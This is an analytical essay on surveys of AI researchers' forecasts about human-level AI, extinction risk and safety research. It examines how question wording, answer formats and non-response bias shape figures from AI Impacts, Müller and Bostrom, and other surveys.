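In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, but the mean on the general Extinction question was 16.2%. The questionnaire gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and permanent disempowerment seems to be another. The 16.2% therefore seems to cover only some of the outcomes included in the 9%.

Grace and colleagues consider the two sets of answers close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment. Both medians are 5%, which supports this. But the mean probability for extinction or disempowerment is almost twice the mean for extremely bad outcomes, which is inconsistent with the first being part of the second.

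**Different respondents.** This explanation fails for 2023 because each participant received both the Value question and one Extinction question. The Value question drew 2,704 answers, and the three Extinction versions drew 2,637 in total. Even if the 67 extra people all answered 0% for "extremely bad", leaving them out would raise that mean only from 9.0% to 9.2%. AI Impacts assigned the Extinction versions at random, so those who saw the general version shouldn't differ much from the rest.

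Respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist when they answer the Value question, but not when they answer the Extinction questions. This difference should make the Extinction answers lower than the Value answers, not higher. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing and, if it does, a 9% chance of an extremely bad outcome. HLMI then contributes 0.80 × 9% = 7.2% to her chance of extinction or disempowerment. To reach 16.2%, she needs another nine percentage points from the 20% of futures without HLMI. She would have to put the chance of catastrophe in those futures at 45%, five times the chance she gives if AI does reach human level.

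The gap could arise because the Extinction questions cover all future AI advances, while the Value question covers only the impact of HLMI. The Extinction questions therefore include disasters that weaker systems cause before HLMI arrives, such as an engineered virus that a terrorist group designs with AI's help. In 2023, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. But this difference would explain the whole gap only if respondents thought that AI below human level accounted for roughly half of all the danger, which seems unlikely.

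Respondents to the Value question must divide 100% among five outcomes, whereas an Extinction question has a single blank that takes any number up to 100%. Someone who has no idea what will happen may write 50% in the single blank, because it sounds like "don't know", but put 20% in each of the five boxes. His stated chance of catastrophe would then differ by 30 points even though his view is the same. If one respondent in five answered like this, the two means would be six points apart, which is most of the gap.

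The spread of the answers fits this explanation. The medians are equal, so the gap must come mainly from the higher answers. On the general Extinction question in 2023, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more. On the Value question, only about a tenth gave 25% or more to "extremely bad". Having five boxes discourages high answers, because a respondent who puts 60% in one box has only 40% left for the other four.

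However, the Value question had the same five boxes in 2022, when the mean for "extremely bad" (14%) was close to the mean on the general Extinction question (15.7%). The 2022 comparison is weaker, since only 149 people answered the general Extinction question and sampling error alone could move their mean by 3.5 points either way. The true gap that year might have been five points, but it is unlikely to have been seven. Between the two rounds, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points while the mean on the general Extinction question hardly changed, so something must have lowered the answers to the Value question without affecting those to the Extinction question.

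A change in respondents would not produce this result. The 2023 survey added authors from four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. Far fewer people dropped out in 2023 than in 2022, but if the 2022 dropouts had been unusually relaxed about AI, their absence would have raised the 2022 answers to both kinds of question.

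AI Impacts says it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which could have affected the answers to some questions but not others. For example, respondents who have just read an argument about the dangers of AI may give more weight to an extremely bad outcome than those who have just estimated when robots will be able to fold laundry.

Some respondents may have considered disempowerment "on balance bad", or even neutral, and kept "extremely bad" for extinction. The mean for "on balance bad" was 18% in 2023, which is large enough to allow for this. But it explains the change after 2022 poorly. If respondents had moved disempowerment from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", the mean for "on balance bad" should have risen by several points. It rose by one, while "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" rose by three each.

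The most plausible explanation is that the five boxes hold down high answers. The new question order may have made this effect stronger in 2023, but that is a guess. The team has published the anonymised data, so anyone could compare each person's two answers to see how far individuals contradicted themselves. An average gap of seven points could come from small differences in nearly everyone's answers or, for example, from 28% of respondents giving answers 25 points apart.

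Until someone does this, neither 9% nor 16% can be called the researchers' real estimate, because the same people gave both answers a few minutes apart. Other wording effects in the survey are even larger, but this one affects the number people quote most often.

### Safety research and the speed of progress

A large majority of respondents want society to give AI safety research more priority. The share who chose "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and Portfolio gives 72% for 2024. Most of the increase after 2016 was in "much more", which rose from 14% to 33% by 2022.

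This result doesn't depend on fear of extinction. The questionnaire defines safety research as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to spread the benefits of AI. Respondents' most common worries are also more ordinary. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, and 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. In 2024, 83% said this, and fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. A scenario may cause concern because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and these ratings don't distinguish between the two.

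Support was weaker when respondents were asked about a specific problem. One set of questions covered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI will deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. According to AI Impacts, 54% of respondents in 2023 called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Some researchers may consider the problem serious but think it is too early to make progress on it.

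In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that these respondents were thinking of the general public's concerns. This would explain how a majority could hold that view when a majority also gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance.

Respondents were divided between faster and slower AI progress when asked which global rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

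| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 38% | 34% |

Only 675 people answered in 2023, so the small lead for faster progress that year could be due to chance. The clearest change was in the share who wanted "much slower" progress, which rose from 5% to 9%, but the overall number who wanted slower progress did not grow.

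Many respondents who see a serious danger still don't want AI progress to slow down. In 2024, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 34% preferred slower progress. If the groups who answered the two questions held similar views, at least 17% of respondents saw that much risk and still preferred the current speed or a faster one. They may expect AI to save many lives through medicine, or doubt that a delay would make it safer.

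Respondents also have to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". This removes a common objection to slowing down, which is that a careful laboratory would lose ground to a reckless one. A person who prefers slower progress under that assumption might oppose a pause that binds only one company or country.

These answers predate the incidents and calls for restraint of 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that almost 40% of researchers in an online poll wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. The news site Cybernews ran the poll from 1 to 9 October 2026. It had only 103 respondents, so the margin of error is more than nine points either way, and the figure is compatible with no change since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic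 risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That total includes people who want to stop, an option that the AI Impacts question doesn't offer.

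## How wording and sampling change the answers

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected an even chance of human-level AI in 17, 34 or 93 years, depending on how the question was asked. AI Impacts can measure this effect because it writes several versions of some questions and assigns them to respondents at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, country, optimism and everything else, apart from small chance differences, so a large gap between their answers must come from the versions. The gap doesn't show which version produces the better forecast.

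The effect of sampling is harder to test than that of wording, because nobody can randomly assign who responds to a survey. The evidence that respondents resemble colleagues who didn't respond is therefore indirect.

### A year or a probability

Every timing question comes in two forms. In 2023, half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach each one. The other half saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) and estimated how likely HLMI was by each. For most other milestones, the last date was 50 years ahead. The 40-year date began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds stayed comparable.

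Respondents who answered with years gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years (by 2040), compared with 34 years (by 2057) for those who answered with probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two halves of the sample equally. Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know which form of the question is more accurate.

The numbers of years printed in the question may be part of the cause. Someone with no firm view who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might write 10%, 30% and 60%, which implies a 50% chance in a little over thirty years. If she were asked instead how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, she might write a round number such as 20. This is a guess, as Grace and colleagues offer no explanation.

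Some respondents also misunderstood the task. In 2023, 196 people gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, even though an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. Seven of them gave figures that added to 100%, as if dividing one total among the three dates. The team removed these answers.

Answers to the two forms differed by 17 years, which is more than the 13 years the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement is still good evidence that opinion changed, because both rounds mixed the two forms in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the overall 2022 answer of 37 years.

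### Tasks or occupations

The gap is much wider between HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

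The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio, and the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues gives 2136 as the 2016 forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still longer than a working life.

The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) should be close together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. On that reading, FAOL can't come after HLMI, and a forecast that puts it decades later is inconsistent. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possible explanations.

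One possible explanation for the gap is the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which comes before the HLMI question but not the FAOL questions. Respondents who fear a war or a collapse of research would give later dates for FAOL. But the early part of the forecasts suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gap. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so its chance by 2037 was probably around 30%. The chance of FAOL by 2037 was 10%. If fear of disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-in-three chance that a disaster would cripple science by 2037.

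The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it. A person who has just pictured a surgeon dealing with an unexpected bleed may be more cautious about "all occupations" than someone who has read a one-sentence definition of HLMI. The team could test this by asking some respondents about FAOL before the individual occupations.

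Of the occupations that people named, the largest group, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical jobs, ahead of the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). If respondents expect work like their own to be among the last that machines take over, they must also expect the premise of the Argument question, that AI systems do nearly all research and development, to come true late. But they may have named such jobs because they had just answered a question about AI researchers, and because most people know the difficult parts of their own job better than those of other jobs.

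Respondents may also have interpreted the two questions differently. When the team tested its questions before the survey, some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some respondents may also have answered for the year when machines will actually replace workers, though the question says "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake when it states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, but people checked it. The report also estimates that framing shifts answers by ten to fifteen years within a single definition, slightly less than the 17 years found for HLMI in 2023.

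Grace and colleagues derived a third estimate from respondents' experience. They asked how far each person's area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it, then extended that rate into the future. If a researcher joined five years ago and thinks her area has since covered a fifth of the distance, the rest would take another twenty years. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

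This supports the earlier date less strongly than it seems to. Each projection covers one area of AI, while HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at everything, so its date depends on the slowest area. The calculation also ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first. The first omission makes the estimated date too early and the second makes it too late, and we can't tell which effect is larger.

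The gap matters for the explosion questions because two of them count time from the arrival of HLMI. Respondents who picture the machines of 2047 may have a very different world in mind from those who picture the machines of 2116 when they estimate what will happen two years later. AI Impacts has not published a version of these questions that counts from FAOL.

### Example odds and open questions

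An experiment outside the AI Impacts series produced a far larger effect. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer as "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

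The experiment changed two things at once, the examples and the form of the answer, so we can't tell which mattered. Its subjects also weren't AI researchers, and Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might reduce the effect.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Katja Grace argues that the result shouldn't change how we read the survey. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to give a whole number should write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 10%, which can't plausibly be clumsy attempts at a tiny number. Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that answers given after such prompts may be no more reliable than ordinary ones.

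The first two arguments count against the idea that people have a tiny probability in mind and round it up. They don't rule out that people have no number in mind and take their sense of scale from the question. In that case, a percentage box would produce answers like 5%, 10% and 50%, a "1 in X" box would produce far smaller ones, and neither would reflect what people believed beforehand. The experiment suggests that the size of such an estimate depends heavily on the form of the question. It doesn't show that researchers secretly think the risk is tiny, and nobody seems to have repeated it on AI researchers.

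Answers also differ when researchers respond in their own words. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Portfolio points out that the two results are compatible. A person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here.

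Small changes in wording often make no difference. In 2023, half of the people who answered the question on AI safety research saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were almost the same as the other half's, and the team combined the two groups.

### The untested wording of the explosion questions

Nobody has randomised the wording of the three explosion questions. The two timing forms apply to the questions about narrow tasks, HLMI and occupations, not to these. The software randomly chooses which explosion question each person gets, but the Speed-up and Superiority questions are about different things, so a difference between their answers isn't a framing effect, although a caption in the 2024 preprint calls them "two framings" of one question.

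A question whose wording pushes answers up by ten points will do so in every round, so medians that hardly changed in seven years don't rule out this bias either.

The results on timing hint at what a test might find. Respondents to the Speed-up question are given two dates, 2 and 30 years after HLMI, and estimate the probability for each. For HLMI itself, this form produces later forecasts than giving respondents a probability and asking for the number of years. A smooth curve through the two Speed-up medians (20% and 80%) reaches 50% roughly ten years after HLMI. If respondents gave the number of years instead, and the effect were as large as for HLMI, the answer would be about five. The typical respondent would then expect a speed-up right at the end of the five-year period in the Argument question, rather than well after it. This is only an illustration, because the effect might be smaller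 for a question about events after HLMI.

The Argument question has a different weakness, which is that it presents only the case for the feedback loop, introduced with "Some people have argued the following". It omits the usual objections, such as that research gets harder over time or that slow experiments and a shortage of chips limit progress. Respondents who already know these objections can apply them, but those who have never thought about an intelligence explosion have about a minute to come up with them.

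A one-sided statement might push answers up, since people tend to agree with an argument they have just read when nothing contradicts it. But attributing the argument to "some people" could push researchers' answers down, because they are used to challenging other people's claims and may read the phrase as a warning. The size of the effect is also uncertain, but even a small effect could matter. In 2023, 53% of respondents put the chance that the argument is correct above 40%. If one respondent in twenty chose "about even chance" instead of "unlikely" because the question presented only one side, the share would have been 48% without that influence.

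The team interviewed researchers and students while designing its new questions, and asked test respondents to think aloud as they took the survey. These methods can show whether people understand a question, but not whether the argument in it persuades them. To test that, the team would need at least three groups. One would see the claim alone, one would see the claim with the argument, and one would see the claim with the argument and a reply. About 300 people receive the question now, and with only 100 in each group a difference of ten points could easily be due to chance, so the experiment would need a larger share of the sample.

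Readers can also introduce errors when they repeat a result without its original wording. *Introducing LEAP*, about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reported a figure of 23% that people took for the chance of rapid AI progress. The figure was actually the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario.

### Who receives the survey and who answers it

For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers at the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, or 10%. The rate in 2022 was about 17%, so it fell in both later rounds.

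Almost a quarter of the 2024 responses came from people the team had invited by mistake, and removing those responses left 1,580. This shouldn't bias the results as long as the team chose which responses to remove based on people's publications and not their answers, but it makes the response rate uncertain. About 10% of eligible authors replied if mistaken invitations were as common as mistaken responses, but only 8% did if almost all the invitations went to the right people.

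Response rates of this size are common. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. According to Grace, O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in their 2025 survey of AI researchers, which is probably the one with the open question.

But a common response rate can still go with a large bias. For an average, the error is

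error = share who didn't respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

In 2023 the average answer to the general Extinction question was 16.2%. If the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 10%, the survey's average is too high by 0.85 × 6.2, or about 5 points, and the average for all authors is about 11%. If they would also have averaged 16.2%, there is no error. With a response rate this low, the error is nearly as large as the difference between respondents and nonrespondents.

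Claims about what a majority believes are especially sensitive to who responds. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This would be a minority view among all the researchers contacted if fewer than 49% of non-respondents shared it, about nine points below the figure for respondents. The argument for an intelligence explosion was given more than a 40% chance of being correct by 53% of respondents, and a difference of less than four points between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to make that a minority view.

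The team tries to keep the difference small by making it hard for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions. It writes to each author individually, and the invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. People who open the survey can view three pages before they have to answer a question, and only the third mentions extinction. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any.

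The team also pays respondents. In October 2023 it offered $50 or an equivalent donation to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey takes about 16 minutes, so $50 gives even people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to take part. Their answers should help balance those of people who would have responded for free because they care about the subject.

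### Differences between groups

To see who was missing, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from 2023.

| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with the base rate | How the group's answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% | Hardly at all on the Value and Extinction questions |
| Women | 66% | Less probability on extreme outcomes, good or bad |
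| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant effect of citations on HLMI dates |
| People in Asia | 84% | HLMI 11 years earlier, and a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment |

The answers in the last row come from people who took their first degree in Asia. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among those who took theirs in North America or Europe. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, people who studied in Asia also expected HLMI earlier than those who studied in North America.

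The abstract of the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues states that most groups responded at similar rates, but figures of 61% and 66% don't fit that description well. Still, correcting for these groups would change little. Women were only about one in ten of the people checked. If half of all authors work in Asia and they responded at 84% of the base rate, they would make up 42% of respondents. Restoring the missing eight points would bring the date for HLMI forward by about one year and slightly raise the estimates of extinction risk, so this particular bias makes researchers look less worried than they are.

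Industry staff are a bigger problem because the survey misses many of them. Frontier AI companies have been publishing less at the six venues, and Portfolio reports that the team thinks this probably left their researchers under-represented in the 2024 round. People who don't publish there aren't invited, so comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect their absence. They might also answer differently from the industry staff who do publish.

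This gap matters more for an intelligence explosion than for most topics in the survey. People inside these companies can see how much of the research AI already does and where it gets stuck, while many academics rely on what the companies choose to release. Insiders might therefore give higher or lower answers. They also have financial and personal reasons to believe in their own products, so including them would add both knowledge and bias. The preprint compares groups for the HLMI dates, the Value question and the Extinction questions, but not for the three explosion questions.

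The team also asked how much respondents had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more. On the Value question, both groups gave a median of 5% to "extremely bad", but those who had thought more about the subject gave 15% to "extremely good", compared with 10% in the other group.

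In another table in the preprint, 71% of the group who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. That can't be right if the group's median was 5%, so it is best to ignore the 71%.

### The dispute over participation bias

Some critics believe the survey mostly reflects people who were already worried about AI. Others say many respondents skipped the extinction questions or quit the survey in disapproval. Grace answers both criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ and refutes the second. Only a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version of the extinction question because the software gave the others a different version. Of the people who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even if all the missing people were the least worried, the median answer would still be 5%.

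On the objection about worried participants, Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that a few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer that almost all AI safety researchers would give. Respondents who had thought about them little or not at all had the same median as the full sample.

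This is strong evidence that the 5% median isn't due to safety researchers. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which is more sensitive to very high answers. Suppose the most engaged tenth of respondents average 40% on the general Extinction question but would make up only a twentieth of a representative sample. Correcting for that would lower the overall mean from 16.2% to about 15%.

Respondents who had never thought about the topic still agreed to take the survey, but researchers who consider the whole subject foolish may have refused, and Grace's evidence does not rule this out. In 2024 the team gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve of the nearly 20,000 people invited that year did so. Two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down or a shift of attention from present problems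 to long-term risks. Grace estimates from this that people who refused for such reasons could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high.

If 10% of the non-respondents in 2023 refused for this reason and would all have given catastrophe no chance, they would make up 8.5% of all authors. The share who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which is the survey's best-known result on risk, would fall from 58% to 53%, still a majority. If the same people also rejected the argument for an intelligence explosion, the share who give it more than a 40% chance would fall from 53% to about 48%, so a majority would no longer give the argument a substantial chance.

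The organisations named on an invitation could also attract some people and repel others. In 2022, Grace sent out invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning about AI. Response rates were similar across logos, at 8–9% before most of the reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the message. A logo could also change the answers without changing the rate, for example by attracting fifty worried researchers and putting off fifty sceptical ones. Comparing the answers under each logo would be a better test.

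Critics have also asked whether the team might shape the results to please Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the 2023 round. Grace replies that money for this work is easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can check the analysis, because the team registered its plan in advance and published the anonymised answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2024) also introduced open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing them. None of this covers the choice of questions, and a team with other interests might have put a rebuttal next to the argument for an intelligence explosion, or asked about the harm that a delay in AI would cause.

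A more basic objection is that even experts have no valid technical basis for such forecasts. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates. She defends them by pointing out that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it. A survey can disprove that claim even if its forecasts are inaccurate, and for this purpose it matters less whether the true median is 3% or 10%.

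The disagreement among respondents is harder to dismiss. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". Grace concedes that with answers this far apart, most individuals must be far from correct, though an average of many poor estimates can still be good. Averaging works when people's errors are independent and cancel out. It wouldn't correct an error that researchers share, and the framing results show that a change in wording can shift a whole group's answers in the same direction.

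Hanania's conclusion goes too far, since 72% of the same respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority. But many researchers may not realise how much they disagree about the forecasts. In 2023 the team asked 671 people how much their view of when HLMI will arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

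## Single surveys that used other definitions

In one survey outside the AI Impacts series, respondents put the chance that human-level AI turns out badly for humanity at about one in three. In another, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys were more than a decade apart and put different questions to different groups of people.

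### Four groups behind one average

The one-in-three figure comes from Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They sent about 549 invitations and counted 170 responses. A person who belonged to two groups answered once but counted in both.

Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, which here meant a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then estimated the chance that, within two years and within thirty years after HLMI, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence. The last question was almost the same as the Value question.

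| Group | Responses | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) | Extremely bad only (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 36% | 24% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% | 19% | 6% |
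| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of about 549 | 10% | 75% | 31% | 18% |

The two conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses, so the overall figures mostly reflect their views. Together, the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors gave bad outcomes an average chance of 20%.

Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also write that the vast majority of the AGI group do technical work. That group also differed in that its members were committed to building general AI and had come to Oxford for meetings that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, one of which was about the impacts and risks of AGI. People who attend such a meeting have probably thought more about catastrophe than most of their colleagues, and may have come because they were already worried.

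The philosophy and AGI groups gave bad outcomes almost the same probability, even though the AGI group thought superintelligence was more likely to come soon. The AGI group's median probability for superintelligence within thirty years was 30 percentage points higher than the philosophy group's. Many people in the philosophy group were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.

The most-cited authors are the group most similar to the conference authors in the AI Impacts survey. They gave superintelligence a 50% chance within thirty years, the same as the 2016 median on the Superiority question, and a 5% chance within two years, compared with 10% in 2016. But the match at thirty years could be a coincidence, because the questions differ in ways that push the answers in opposite directions. Müller and Bostrom count the years from a weaker machine, which has further to go, and being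 vastly cheaper than a human worker doesn't count toward superintelligence. On the other hand, their superintelligence only has to cover most professions, while the Superiority question requires all of them.

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom report that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That fits the overall median probability of 75%, but the median among the most-cited authors was only 50%. Every group's median for superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 15% or lower, and Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts consider a fast takeoff unlikely.

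The 31% also comes from a question about the impact of HLMI. The results appear under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", so the figure is easy to misread as the chance that superintelligence goes badly. Respondents who doubted that superintelligence would ever follow still had to answer, and may have been thinking of unemployment or surveillance.

Some people refused to answer on principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether such refusals distorted the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by email, three of whom replied. They compared only the dates given for HLMI and found no sign that non-respondents expected it later, but three replies from 28 people are too few to rule that out.

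In 1973, the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists about machine intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### The Value question with a weaker machine

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that reused the Value question but changed the definition of HLMI for most respondents. Under the new definition, HLMI exists when machines collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks come from O\*NET, a database of what current occupations involve.

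This definition is easier to meet than the AI Impacts one, because it leaves out up to a tenth of tasks and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people. If AI research is in that tenth, machines could meet the definition without being able to start the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

The team wrote to all 2,652 authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 524 responded. It also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and the 84 who replied saw the original definition. The results for the Value question combine 373 answers from both groups.

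The median probability was 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". The mean for "extremely bad" was 7%, compared with 9% in 2016. About one in nine respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 100%, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be overconfident.

To summarise the five answers in one number, the team scored the outcomes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad":

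score = 2 × extremely good + on balance good − on balance bad − 2 × extremely bad

The result was 0.59, about midway between neutral (0) and "on balance good" (1). The team gives 0.52 for 2016, and the difference could be due to chance. A figure caption calls 0.59 the median score, but the published means for 2016 produce exactly 0.52, so both figures are probably means. Applying the formula to the published means from the other surveys puts them all on one scale:

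| Survey or group | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy conference | 2012 | 0.05 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences | 2012 | 0.21 |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek association | 2013 | 0.67 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 2013 | 0.51 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 0.52 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 0.59 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 0.29 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 0.39 |

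Every score is positive. The gap between the Greek researchers and the philosophy group, who answered within six months of each other, is more than twice any change between rounds of the AI Impacts survey. The groups were small, but the gap suggests that the choice of respondents affects the score at least as much as the year does.

Optimism among conference authors fell only after 2019, judging by the scores in the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys, which all drew on the same two conferences. The weaker definition might have raised the 2019 score, since a less capable machine seems less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between people who saw the two definitions, but with at most 84 people in the smaller group, they could have missed a modest difference.

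As in the earlier example of Mira, a heavier weight on extinction could reverse the result. The other four outcomes contribute 0.73 to the score, and the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 7%, so the score would fall to zero if extinction counted as about −10 instead of −2.

The easier definition didn't produce an earlier forecast for HLMI. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2060, compared with 2058 when the team analysed the 2016 answers in the same way. Among people who had also answered in 2016 and saw the harder definition again, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but only 49 of them gave usable answers and the change could be due to chance.

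### Whether a catastrophe is "plausible"

Some surveys ask whether researchers agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in 2022 who work on natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

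This doesn't translate into a probability, because people differ on how likely something must be before it is plausible. Two researchers who both put the chance at 3% could give opposite answers. Unlike the AI Impacts Extinction questions, the statement covers a war-sized catastrophe from which humanity recovers, but it might not cover a peaceful and permanent loss of human control, which those questions might. It is also about decisions that AI systems make, so it might not cover a terrorist group using AI to design a virus.

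Milder statements can get higher agreement. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Even someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely can agree with that. The survey started from the wide range of P(doom) estimates by well-known researchers, from practically zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), but its question about concern can't distinguish between most of the positions in that range.

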